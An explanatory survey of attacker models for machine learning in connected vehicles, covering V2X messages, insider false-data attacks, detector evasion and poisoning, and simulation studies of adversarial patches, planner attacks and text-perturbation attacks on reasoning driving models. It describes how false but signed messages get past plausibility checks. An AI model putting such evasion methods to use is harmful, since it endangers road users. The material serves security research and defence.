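# Attacker models for machine learning in connected vehicles: goals, capabilities, knowledge and simulation experiments

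## Connected vehicles, their learned components and what an attacker model is

A connected vehicle is a road vehicle that exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside units and sometimes devices that pedestrians or cyclists carry. Engineers call this exchange V2X (vehicle-to-everything). Much of the software that acts on this data, or on data from the vehicle's own cameras and laser scanners, relies on machine learning, so its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An attacker model is a written set of assumptions about the access, goals, capabilities and knowledge of someone who tries to make such a system fail. Researchers write one before they test a system, because the result holds only for the attacker they assumed.

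Mass-produced cars with V2X radios, most of them Volkswagens, have been on European roads since 2019 but are still a small minority of traffic. In China, manufacturers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with a factory-fitted radio in the first half of 2026, about 4% of the market, as 范 (2026) reported in the National Business Daily article *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？*. Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* describes a 2026 draft rule from India's road ministry that would require V2V equipment on every newly built vehicle, including two-wheelers.

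### What the vehicles send, and what receivers do with it

The most common broadcast is the status message, which gives the sender's position, speed and heading. Europe's version is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), and North America's is the Basic Safety Message (BSM). Under the current European specification, *TS 103 900* (2026) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), the message also includes the time, the vehicle's dimensions and type, and which of its systems are active.

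*Cooperative Awareness Messages' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes* (Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger, 2023) describes how the sending rate depends on the car's movement. Every 0.1 seconds, the software checks whether the car has turned by 4 degrees, moved 4 metres or changed speed by 0.5 m/s since its last message, and if so it sends another. Otherwise, it sends one after a second. At 50 km/h a car covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds, so it should send a message every 0.3 seconds. Measurements on three Volkswagen models fit this. In towns, rates of 2.5 and 3.33 messages a second made up about 70% of the total, and on country roads five a second was usual.

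A hazard message reports an event, such as emergency braking or a stationary vehicle. European standards call it a Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM). In *CAMASA*, Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 40 million status messages and 2 million hazard messages from production cars in the Italian city of Modena. Nearly all the hazard messages concerned traffic building up or a stationary vehicle, and only 2,182 reported a general dangerous situation. The third type, the shared-perception message, lists objects detected by the sender's sensors, such as a pedestrian hidden from everyone else by a parked van. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) specifies it under the abbreviation CPM.

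Applications in the receiving car turn these broadcasts into warnings or control commands. *VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023) describes how two of them work under the North American standard. The emergency-brake application warns the driver if the status message carries a hard-braking flag and the sender is ahead and within a certain distance. In Europe the same application uses hazard messages. The intersection application computes the time and distance to the crossing for its own car and each approaching car, and warns the driver when two cars' values roughly match. If a sender understates its speed, it seems to arrive later than it will, so the warning may not come.

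Platooning relies more heavily on the messages, because cars follow a leader at short gaps and set their speed partly from the speeds and accelerations that the cars ahead broadcast. The short gaps save fuel and road space but leave little margin for error in those values. *Misbehavior Detection and Prevention in Connected, Automated Driving* (Kargl, 2021) shows a platoon in which one member broadcasts an acceleration of −30 m/s², as if braking violently, making the cars behind it brake. That is about three times the acceleration of gravity and more than any ordinary car can achieve, so even a crude check could reject it, but a false value of −8 m/s² would be harder to rule out.

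### Why a valid signature is not enough

V2X systems use digital signatures to keep outsiders from broadcasting such values. The sender computes a signature from the message and a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate. The check fails if the message has changed in transit. Only enrolled vehicles and roadside units get certificates. The certificate, which ETSI calls an authorization ticket, also lists the kinds of message its holder may send.

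A permanent certificate would let anyone with a few radio receivers follow a car around a city. Vehicles therefore carry short-lived pseudonym certificates, which contain no name or number plate, and change them along with their other identifiers. This only partly protects privacy. Iandolo and colleagues, who wanted continuous trajectories for research, rejoined the tracks of cars whose identifiers had changed mid-journey. An attacker whose car can sign with several certificates at the same time can also pose as several cars, which is known as a Sybil attack.

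A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of an enrolled key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not reveal the holder's civil identity. It also does not prove that the car is where the message puts it, because the signing unit will sign a false position too. Signatures exclude outsiders, who have no valid key, but they do not stop insiders, who are attackers with valid credentials for the network.

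In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated a collision caused by an insider's false report. A stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind it was barely moving, but its software set a target speed of 18 m/s based on the report, and two seconds later it hit the stationary car at 6.57 m/s. The simulator's safe-speed check was off while message-driven commands were active, so the run shows how a false message can lead to a collision. It does not estimate how often a car with working radar would crash.

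Misbehaviour detection, the second line of defence, is software that looks for false content in correctly signed messages. The simplest form is a plausibility check, a fixed rule that flags impossible or inconsistent values. Ansari and colleagues give the example of three authentic messages from one sender in which the reported position jumps erratically. Other detectors compare a message with what neighbouring cars report, or track how trustworthy each sender has been. Some detectors are trained models, which have weaknesses of their own.

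### The learned components

Trained models sit at several points in a connected vehicle, and an attacker reaches each by a different route:

- Camera and lidar perception. Neural networks turn images and laser-scanner (lidar) measurements into a list of objects, lanes and signs. Nobody has to touch the car to interfere with them; Kargl cites manipulated traffic signs as an indirect attack on the sensors.
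- Trajectory prediction. A model takes the recent positions of nearby road users and estimates where they will go next. Iandolo and colleagues describe a predictor, CAMNet, that gets those positions from status messages. It can follow a car that a lorry hides from view, but a false position in a message goes straight into the model.
- Misbehaviour detectors. One recent design, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), learns its classifications by trial and reward and has to cope with incomplete data.
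- Intrusion detection inside the car. The control units for engine, brakes and steering exchange short messages over shared wiring, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN). Trained detectors look for malicious messages there. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) tests whether an attacker can disguise such messages while keeping them consistent with the normal traffic around them.
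- Models that many vehicles train jointly. In federated learning each car trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model, which a server combines. The data stays in the car, so the server has little against which to check a suspicious update.

Attacks on these models are of two main types. One is evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model, but not the model itself, so that it gives a wrong output. V2X data often arrives with gaps. In the paper on the reinforcement-learning detector, for example, the attacker fills these gaps with values chosen to pass for ordinary incomplete data, so that the detector lets the manipulated messages through. The paper also considers an attacker who creates the gaps.

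Poisoning means changing the training data or training updates so that the resulting model is faulty. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which proposes a jointly trained detector for a whole fleet, considers an attacker who controls one or more of the participating cars and sends corrupted updates. Detection then gets worse for every car that uses the model. Unlike an evader, who has to manipulate the input at the moment of the attack, a poisoner can act long in advance without ever coming near the victim.

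### The four parts of an attacker model

Access is the attacker's position relative to the system, such as an enrolled car with valid keys or a roadside radio transmitter with none. The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, and it should be specific enough that an experimenter can tell whether it happened. Capability covers what the attacker can observe, change or send, how much of it, how often and from where. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the target, including its learned model, training data and defences. It can range from everything (white-box) to little more than the model's outputs (black-box).

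An attacker model for the simulated crash might assume a car with valid credentials (access) whose operator wants the car behind to collide with it (goal). The operator can put any value in the speed field of the car's own status messages, at the normal sending rate (capability), and knows that following cars take a target speed from that field (knowledge). The attack is the broadcast of 46.19 m/s from a standstill. The vulnerability is in the victim's software, which follows a reported speed without checking it against another source. A risk rating is a separate judgement of how serious the attack is, so two teams can agree on the whole attacker model and still disagree about the rating. Ansari and colleagues, for instance, rate each attack in their collection as low, medium or high risk according to how easily an attacker can repeat it, how much harm it does and how hard it is to notice.

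In *On Attacker Models and Profiles for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rocchetto and Tippenhauer (2016) reviewed work on computer-controlled physical systems such as power grids and water plants, and found "attacker model", "attack model" and "threat model" used as synonyms. Familiar labels such as "hacktivist" and "cybercriminal" were also used loosely. When they ran clustering algorithms on 23 published attacker descriptions, those with the same label mostly failed to group together, except for insiders.

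*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* assumes an insider with valid credentials, an outside radio attacker who can jam signals, replay messages and fake satellite positioning, and the poisoner. It rules out tampering with vehicle hardware, attacks through the supply chain and anything that needs prolonged physical access. The three descriptions are clear about access and largely clear about capability, but they don't specify what the insider knows about the detector, and a learned detector's score can depend heavily on that knowledge.

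A detector with a single rule can show how much its evaluation depends on the assumed attacker. The detector divides the distance between a sender's last two reported positions by the time between them, and raises an alarm if the result disagrees with the reported speed. *VeReMi*, a public dataset of simulated attacks (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018), includes two attackers to which one can apply this rule by hand. Both falsify only their position.

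The first attacker reports a new random position every second, somewhere in a simulated part of Luxembourg about 4 km long and 900 m wide. Successive positions are on average more than a kilometre apart, which implies a speed of over 1,000 m/s, so the rule catches nearly every message. The second attacker adds the same offset to each true position, 250 m along one map axis and 150 m along the other. Successive false positions are as far apart as the true ones, so the implied speed is correct and the rule never raises an alarm. Every receiver still places the car about 290 m from where it is.

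This detector would seem secure to someone who considered only the random attacker, but it is useless against the constant offset. Van der Heijden and colleagues found in tests that a speed check and a limit on the sender's plausible distance catch different attacks, and they recommend work on combining such checks. An adaptive attacker, who knows of a defence and changes the attack to get round it, could use a constant offset small enough to pass both checks.

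### Why most experiments are simulated

Road trials of such attacks would need many equipped cars, and some of the attacks aim to cause accidents. Van der Heijden and colleagues consider field studies prohibitively expensive for this kind of work, and note that purely mathematical models usually simplify a great deal to stay manageable. Simulation can also be slow. Computing 100 seconds of dense Luxembourg traffic, with hundreds of cars, took a few hours, largely because of the radio signals. But simulation provides ground truth, a record of what really happened against which to score a detector. The simulator holds every car's exact position and speed, and the *VeReMi* dataset stores these for each message that a car sends. Gaber and colleagues likewise log each vehicle's physical state separately from what it reported. The Modena recordings lack ground truth. Roadside units collected the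 positions that the cars broadcast, without an independent measurement of where each car was, so a false report among those 40 million messages would not be labelled as false.

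## Describing the attacker's access, motive and reach

Before running a simulation, an experimenter has to decide what kind of attacker to model. Computer security has had a standard attacker model since 1983, but it fits road traffic badly, and researchers have proposed several replacements.

### An attacker who controls the whole network

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) wanted a precise way to decide whether two people can exchange a secret over a hostile network. Their attacker, the "saboteur", can obtain any message that passes through the network, hold it back and replace it with another. The saboteur is also a legitimate user who can start a conversation with anyone. The only limits are that nobody can decrypt a message without the right key or tamper with the directory of public keys.

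In Dolev and Yao's first example, a saboteur learns a secret without breaking any encryption. User A encrypts the secret with user B's public key, attaches A's name unencrypted and sends the message. To confirm receipt, B has to encrypt the same secret with the sender's public key and return it. The saboteur intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with the saboteur's own and forwards it to B. B follows the protocol and encrypts the secret with the saboteur's public key, so the saboteur can read the reply. Dolev and Yao proved that the exchange becomes safe if A and B put their names inside the encrypted part. Adding another layer of encryption on top of that makes it breakable again.

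A "Dolev-Yao attacker" now means anyone who can read, alter, redirect and invent messages but cannot break the cryptography. This is still a good choice for testing protocols, because a protocol that withstands someone with total control of the network also withstands anyone with less. *EAIA* (2024), which proposes a way for cars on a 5G network to prove their identity anonymously, assumes a Dolev-Yao attacker who replays old messages and forges credentials.

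For misbehaviour detection, it is too strong to assume that an attacker decides what each car receives. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) points out that such an attacker could deliver only the messages that support a false story. A detector that compares senders would have nothing to compare. A real attacker transmits from a particular place, typically with a range of 100 to 500 metres. Jamming a message while listening to it is also risky, because another receiver may still get it. Researchers therefore usually assume that the attacker is one node among others, with the same physical limits but perhaps a stronger signal.

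The Dolev-Yao model is also too vague because it does not represent whether a message is true. A car that signs a false report of its own position is still following the protocol. The model also omits what the attacker wants to happen on the road. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer's *CPDY* (2016) partly addresses these gaps by adding physical interactions to the Dolev-Yao rules. In *Autonomous Vehicle*, Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018) call the Dolev-Yao attacker unrealistic and instead describe an attacker by objective, ability to communicate and computing power. They found no well-defined attacker model for self-driving cars.

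### A label with four fields

The scheme that most later work on vehicle networks builds on comes from Raya and Hubaux (2007), in *Securing vehicular ad hoc networks*. They classify an attacker by four choices:

- Insider or outsider. Without a certified public key, an outsider can mount fewer kinds of attack.
- Malicious or rational. A malicious attacker wants to do harm, gains nothing personally and may ignore the cost. A rational attacker wants a benefit, which makes the method and the target easier to predict.
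- Active or passive. An active attacker transmits messages or signals, while a passive one only listens.
- Local or extended. A local attacker may control several cars or roadside units, but all in a limited area. An extended attacker controls units scattered across the network.

Raya and Hubaux write the result as a short code. In I2.R.A.L, I2 means that the attacker controls two insiders, R stands for rational, A for active and L for local. This code would fit two drivers on the same stretch of motorway who report a nonexistent obstacle for their own benefit. O stands for outsiders, M for malicious, P for passive and E for extended, and an asterisk allows any value. Denial of service, for example, is labelled \*.M.A.L, with an asterisk in the first position because jamming a radio channel requires no credentials.

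Whether the attacker is modeled as malicious or rational affects which attacks an experimenter should allow in a simulation. A malicious driver might plan a crash that involves their own car, which a rational driver will not do, so a search for the worst case has to include attacks that also hurt the attacker.

Whether an attacker is local or extended matters most for attacks that depend on distance. In what Raya and Hubaux call a wormhole, an attacker picks up correctly signed messages in one place, sends them over a fast link and broadcasts them somewhere else, which takes at least two units far apart. In a "bush telegraph" attack, the attacker controls a chain of relays, each of which adds an error small enough for its neighbours to tolerate. If ten relays each shift a reported obstacle by 5 metres in the same direction, the last receiver places it 50 metres from its originally reported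 position.

These categories are still used almost two decades later. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) repeats the definitions of insider, rational and active attackers nearly unchanged, and *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) classifies its threats as internal or external and as passive or active.

### How an attacker becomes an insider

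The letter I covers several kinds of access that give the attacker very different powers. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe three routes. First, a car's owner can tamper with a sensor, or feed false readings into the internal wiring, without changing the software or keys. The car then signs and broadcasts the false values itself. Second, a more skilled owner can replace the software that composes the messages. Keeping the keys in a protected chip does not prevent this, because the chip signs whatever the software passes to it. Third, an attacker can extract the keys, perhaps from an old unit with ordinary storage.

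An attacker who only tampers with a sensor is limited to one moving car and the messages that car would send anyway. An attacker who has the keys doesn't need a car and can sign messages on a laptop beside the road or copy the keys to several devices. Both are I1 at the start, so a written attacker model should state how the attacker gained access.

Many researchers treat roadside units as fully trusted, but van der Heijden and colleagues object that anyone can physically reach these units, and that they are valuable targets if cars give their messages extra weight. An attack on a unit may begin outside the network, as *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* notes, but a compromised unit behaves like an insider.

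### The driver who wants an empty lane

Ponikwar, Hof and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model*, argue for attacker models tied to particular applications. They extend Raya and Hubaux's scheme so that an attacker can be static or dynamic, can act individually or cooperatively, and can have an opportunistic motive as well as a malicious or rational one. "Dynamic" could mean either that the attacker moves or that the attacker changes tactics, so anyone who uses the term in a specification should specify which.

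One example attacker is a "speedster", a driver who sends false hazard warnings so that other cars clear the lane. The driver is an insider because the attack requires valid credentials. The motive is rational because the driver saves time. The attack is active, and one person can carry it out from one car.

Suppose the speedster drives at 130 km/h and the cars ahead in its lane at 100 km/h. The gap closes at 8.3 metres a second, so a driver 300 metres ahead who receives the warning has about 36 seconds to change lanes. In Europe the warning can travel beyond the range of the speedster's radio, because receivers may forward hazard messages across a target area. The attacker still counts as local, because that classification depends on where the attacker's own units are, not on how far the false message spreads.

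The motive limits the attack too. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that a report of an imaginary traffic jam can slow approaching cars enough to cause a real one, and the speedster would then be stuck in it. A rational driver would do better to report an object in one lane than to report a blocked road. Even then, the car that reported the object soon drives through its supposed position. A detector could detect the contradiction if it can still link the report and the car's later position message to one sender, which is harder if the car changes its pseudonym in between.

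### Attackers who never join the network

Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to confuse cameras does not fit these categories well. The person has no credentials, so "outsider" is correct but uninformative. Raya and Hubaux define an active attacker as one who can generate packets or signals and a passive attacker as one who eavesdrops, and a person with stickers does neither. Their scheme covers attacks on messages and explicitly excludes tampering with vehicle electronics. In *Revisiting attacker model for smart vehicles*, Petit, Feiri and Kargl (2014) criticized attacker models for often being too network-oriented. They followed the data through its life in the system to find where someone could attack it.

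Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2018), in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, apply that idea to all of perception. They start with the road object and call its visible traits, such as colour, shape and behaviour, its phenotype. During acquisition, a sensor or radio picks up a signal from the object. During processing, software matches the measurements and messages to objects and tracks them. Storage holds the tracks, maps, settings and algorithms.

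Attackers can target each stage. A Ground Truth Falsifier alters the road object, for example by defacing a sign or painting false road markings. This category covers the stop-sign attacker, who did not fit the earlier ones. A Sensor Blinder shines a light into a camera during acquisition. An attacker can burden the processing stage by surrounding a real car with ghost vehicles, so that the software has more candidates to consider when it matches a message to an object. An Evil Sensor Calibrator changes a sensor's stored settings or turns the camera slightly in the wrong direction.

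Monteuuis and colleagues also add a fifth choice to Raya and Hubaux's four, between a direct attacker, who acts on the main target, and an indirect attacker, who reaches it through something else. They count altering a road sign "for fun" as direct and altering it to fool a car as indirect. The camera records the same damaged sign either way, so the distinction would not change an experiment on it. The distinction is more useful for badmouthing, in which an attacker spreads false accusations about a car until the network excludes it. The victim may never receive a false message, so a test that examined only the victim's inputs could miss the attack.

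Their "passive" category works less well. They suggest that a weather hazard could count as a passive attacker, which would put it in the same class as an eavesdropper.

### Three attackers under three schemes

The table applies the schemes to the speedster, to a mechanic who installs altered firmware for money, and to a group that has taken over five roadside units to disrupt a city's traffic. "Static" and "dynamic" refer to movement.

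| Attacker | Raya and Hubaux | Ponikwar and colleagues | Monteuuis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who sends false hazard warnings to clear a lane | I1.R.A.L | Insider, rational, active, local, dynamic, individual | Insider, rational, active, local, direct; Communication Deceiver (processing) |
| Mechanic whose firmware feeds one car false sensor values | No label for the tampering; I1.R.A.L for false messages the car then sends | Insider through the customer's car, rational, active, local, static, individual | Insider on the car's internal network, rational, active, local, direct; In-vehicle Manipulator (storage) |
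| Group that sends false messages from five roadside units across a city | I5.M.A.E | Insider, malicious, active, extended, static, cooperative | Insider, malicious, active, extended, direct; Communication Deceiver (processing) |

The mechanic is the hardest attacker to classify. Monteuuis and colleagues devote a family of attackers to the "Evil Mechanic", who can, for instance, swap a camera for one with faulty detection software. Altered firmware can keep sending false messages over the car's internal network long after the mechanic has unplugged the laptop. The attack then moves with the car, although the mechanic is static. A mechanic who alters thirty cars from different towns is also an extended attacker.

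*Automotive HSMs* (2026), which deals with the chips that protect a car's cryptographic keys, uses "insider" differently, for people with authorised access inside a manufacturer, supplier or service organisation who might misuse the tools that sign firmware. It calls someone who works only through the diagnostic port a "local logical attacker". A mechanic with only that access could thus be an insider to the V2X network, through the customer's car, but not to the manufacturer.

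Raya and Hubaux give the mechanic and the speedster who sends false messages the same label. Monteuuis and colleagues separate them, but put the speedster and the roadside group in one type, Communication Deceiver, which covers anyone who sends authentic messages with false content. They distinguish the speedster from the group only by scope and motive, whereas Ponikwar and colleagues also record that the group cooperates.

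### Where equal labels hide different attacks

The random and constant-offset attackers from *VeReMi* could both be labelled I1.M.A.L, but a simple speed check catches nearly all of the random attacker's messages and none of the constant-offset attacker's. An evaluation that described its attacker only by this label could therefore report almost any detection rate.

The number of attackers in the label is also a poor guide to their strength. Many detectors that compare senders assume that more than half of the vehicles in radio range are honest. Two lying vehicles break that assumption if a car hears three others, but not if it hears forty, and the attacker is I2 in both cases. A single car may also sign with several pseudonyms, usually one to three in the models that van der Heijden and colleagues reviewed, so an I1 attacker can look like three vehicles. An experiment also needs numerical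 limits on the messages, such as how many false ones the attacker sends and how far they depart from the truth.

None of the three schemes has a field for what the attacker knows about the defence. In an example from van der Heijden and colleagues, an attacker who knows the highest speed that a plausibility check accepts can claim a speed just below it. There is more to know about a learned detector, including its training data and internal parameters. Monteuuis and colleagues come closest to covering such knowledge with the In-vehicle Miner, an attacker who observes how the perception algorithms behave and whose findings would help other attackers. But the In-vehicle Miner is a separate type of attacker, and the scheme does not require every description to state what the attacker knows about the defence. Chattopadhyay and Lam place attacks on deep learning outside the scope of their model.

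The insider and the poisoner in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* could each be I1.M.A.L, since either could work from a single enrolled car. For the poisoner, "local" is correct about the position but misleading about the damage, which can reach the whole fleet.

### General profiles for physical systems

In work outside road traffic, Rocchetto and Tippenhauer did include the attacker's knowledge. They distinguish an attacker profile, which is a template for a type of person, from an attacker model, which should specify every interaction that person can have with the system. They drew six profiles from the literature: basic user, cybercriminal, hacktivist, insider, nation-state and terrorist. They scored each one low, medium or high on dimensions such as budget, tools, manpower, distance from the system and the wish to stay hidden. The insider, for example, knows the system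 well and works alone with little money, while the terrorist has few hacking skills and does not care about being noticed.

To compare these profiles with published ones, Rocchetto and Tippenhauer turned the scores into the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and computed the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all dimensions. Two profiles that differ by one step on three dimensions are √3, or about 1.73, apart. For 21 of 23 published profiles, the nearest of the six was the expected one. The exceptions were a hacktivist and a terrorist from the same industry white paper, and both were closest to a nation-state. Since the six profiles were written from the same literature, the match shows that they summarise it well, but it is not evidence that real attackers fall into these groups.

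The profiles would help a risk analyst think of attackers who might otherwise go unnoticed. They are less useful for setting up an experiment on a learned detector, because their knowledge scores cover protocols, source code, credentials and the like, but not training data, and a rating of "high" does not specify what an attacker can compute or send. In *A General Framework for Characterizing and Evaluating Attacker Models for CPS Security*, Deloglos (2021) compared eleven attacker models for cyber-physical systems, including that of Monteuuis and colleagues, and still found that the field lacked uniformity. Deloglos also lists the validation of attacker models as a research gap.

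An experimenter who wants to simulate the speedster therefore has to add a written description to the label. For example, the owner of one enrolled car has replaced its message software but cannot extract the keys. The owner wants the cars ahead to leave the left lane and sends warnings only while driving in that lane. The owner also knows that receivers run a learned detector but has never seen its output. Changing any of these conditions could change the experiment's result, even though the label would still be I1.R.A.L.

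## Choosing an attack goal that can be measured

The speedster wants the cars ahead to leave the left lane. To score this motive in a simulator, the experimenter has to decide how many cars must move, how soon, and compared with what. One measure is the share of cars within 300 metres that change lane in the 36 seconds after the warning, minus the share that change lane in the same traffic without a warning, because some drivers would have moved over anyway. Another is the time the speedster saves over the next five kilometres. The results can differ, because an attack that clears the lane saves no time if the displaced cars slow the whole road down.

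### Three levels of effect

An attack on a learned component can have effects at three levels, and each has its own measures.

| Level | Example | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | A detector misses a stop sign in a camera image | Misclassification rate; share of images in which the detector misses an object |
| Vehicle | The car drives over the stop line | Share of runs with a stop-line violation or lane departure; unnecessary braking per kilometre |
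| Traffic and people | The car hits someone, or a queue forms behind it | Collisions per run; impact speed; delay per vehicle |

The rates in the table measure different things. If a car approaches a stop sign for five seconds with a camera taking 20 images a second, the detector has 100 chances to see the sign, but the car crosses the stop line only once. A detector that misses the sign in 70% of images therefore won't necessarily cause a violation in 70% of runs.

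Delay is the actual travel time minus the time the trip would take at the speed limit with no stops. A small experiment may produce too few collisions to compare two attacks, so researchers often also measure time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if they kept their present motion. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds.

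### The goal as an optimisation problem

With a measure chosen, the attacker's task is to find the attack that scores highest on it:

> Choose *a* from *A* to maximise E[ *L*( *y*(*a*, *s*) ) ]

- *a* is one specific attack, such as a particular printed pattern or a particular series of false speeds.
- *A* is the set of attacks that the attacker model allows. Limits on capability go here.
- *s* is the situation, such as the weather, the traffic and the cars' starting positions, which the attacker does not control.
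- *y*(*a*, *s*) is what the system does when attack *a* meets situation *s*. It could be a label, a planned path or an hour of traffic.
- *L*, the loss, turns that behaviour into a number that is higher when the outcome is better for the attacker.
- E is the expected value, meaning the average over situations, weighted by how likely each one is.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to attack driving planners. In its digital attack, *A* contains every change to the front camera's image that shifts each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Some researchers instead have the attacker minimise a loss, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

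Two attacks in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) show how much depends on *L*. The paper simulates interference with the cameras of a driving system called Transfuser on one 1,130-metre route. One attack blurs the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The other adds coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can. The usual benchmark score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the factor by 0.6.

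| Attack on every image | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |
| Blur | 64.8% | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| Strong interference | 0.26% | 1.0 | 0.26 |

If *L* is the loss in driving score, the attacks are almost equally effective. If *L* counts infractions, blur is far more effective, since its penalty factor is about the same as for a dozen collisions with other cars. If the attacker wants the car to stop for no reason, interference is more effective, because it left the car stuck after about three metres with no recorded infractions.

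Averaging *L* over runs can also hide rare, severe crashes. Suppose one attack causes a 20 m/s crash in one run out of 50, and another causes a 0.5 m/s bump in every run. If *L* is impact speed, the second attack has the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.4. If *L* is the square of impact speed, which is proportional to the energy of the crash, the first attack has the higher average, 8 compared with 0.25.

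Many experimenters combine several aims in a weighted sum. Bouzidi and colleagues add up three terms. The first rewards a planned path that runs far forward with little sideways movement, the second rewards sideways movement, and the third rewards short, jerky progress. The first term works against the other two, so the weights largely determine which kind of dangerous path the search will find. *Employing a Model of Computation for Testing and Verifying the Security* (Alnaser, Holland and Sargolzaei, 2024) scores a car between 0 (fail) and 1 (pass) as a weighted average of conditions, such as keeping a minimum distance, and generates scenarios that push the car towards unsafe behaviour. With ten equally weighted conditions, a car that crashed but broke only the distance condition would still score 0.9.

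### Targeted and untargeted goals

An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong behaviour. Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, whose attacks only have to disrupt normal driving. A targeted attacker wants a specific outcome, so *L* has to measure how close the system came to it. Whether the attacker is direct or indirect is a separate distinction, based on how the attack reaches the victim.

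The attacker in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an unusually specific goal, which is to bring a self-driving car to a destination of the attacker's choice while the car obeys the traffic rules and drives smoothly enough that a passenger may not notice. The attacker drives ahead of the car, watches it through a rear camera, and steers it by changing the picture on a screen on the back of the attacking vehicle. In simulation, this worked for 34 of 39 pairs of original and attacker-chosen routes. An evaluation that counted only collisions and traffic violations would have recorded these 34 hijackings as safe trips.

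Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not comparable, because any bad driving can count as success for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack must produce a specific outcome, such as reaching a particular car park. Untargeted results also need a careful baseline. Interfuser, another system that Sahu and colleagues tested, drove so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Under several of the attacks it finished the route, in some runs with a perfect score. With a single route, such differences may come from traffic timing as much as from the attack.

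### Why a fooled model may not mean a misdriven car

Until a few years ago, most researchers who attacked object detectors reported only model-level success. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They printed stop signs with five published or reproduced attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then applied these miss rates to a simulated car that also had tracking, planning and control software. The car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

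The detectors missed the signs in 5% to 71% of images when averaged over distance, depending on the attack, but the car never crossed the stop line.

Object tracking explains much of this, because the tracker keeps a sign on record after the detector stops detecting it. With one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, from Baidu's Apollo driving software, the tracker drops an object only after six consecutive images without a detection. If detection in each image is independent, as in their simulation, a pattern that hides the sign in 60% of images has less than a 5% chance of hiding it in any given six consecutive images. For a pattern that hides it in 98% of images, the chance is 89%.

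The attack also has to work at the right distance. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so the detector has to miss the sign while the car is still farther away than that. One of the patterns made the detector miss the sign in 53% of images overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then designed patterns for the distances that decide whether the car stops, and weighted the sign's apparent sizes by how often each appears in the camera's view on a real approach. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. Against the detector YOLOv5, the overall miss rate rose only from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the car went from never running the sign to running it in all ten trials. In the formula, the gain came mainly from weighting the situations *s* differently, not from a new *L*. The original attackers had spread their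 effort over distances that hardly affect whether the car stops, so their results were weak evidence of what an attacker could do by concentrating on the distances that matter.

This result about separate detectors is old, but researchers still design experiments around it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives it as a central reason for testing attacks on physical hardware, with the car's reactions included. More recent work has measured the same gap in systems whose models output a driving command or a path.

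*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li et al., 2025) found that whether an attack on the model also changes what the car does depends on the attacker's goal. The study placed printed patterns in a simulated town and tested three complete driving systems. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three. For patterns designed to steer the car off course, the paper reports detailed results for two systems, TCP and NEAT. These patterns changed the direction the models output, but the cars stayed on course because rule-based software compared that direction with the GPS route and overrode it. The cars kept to their lane even when the experimenters replaced the model's output with a constant left turn. With the rules switched off, the pattern pushed TCP's car out of its lane, but NEAT's stayed on course, probably because of the controller that converts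 its planned path into steering. The experiment covered only two locations, but it shows that an attacker can control a model's output completely and still not control the car.

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and take the highest-scoring one, without separately checking that it is safe. By the study's own measure, the attack had a 100% success rate on all four, but at-fault collisions occurred in 26% to 51% of scenes. Even for planners with no safety check, the reported success rate was about two to four times the rate of collisions, the outcome most readers would care about.

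Some newer driving models also write out their reasoning, which gives an attacker another output to change. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models by adding typing errors, scrambled words and odd capitals to their text instructions. The first tests were open-loop, meaning that the planned path has no effect on what the model sees next. In these tests, the attacks changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1's written reasoning in 84% of cases. In those cases the planned path led to a collision 7.7% of the time, slightly less often than with clean text. Attacks aimed at the path itself succeeded in only 34% of cases, but they raised the collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%.

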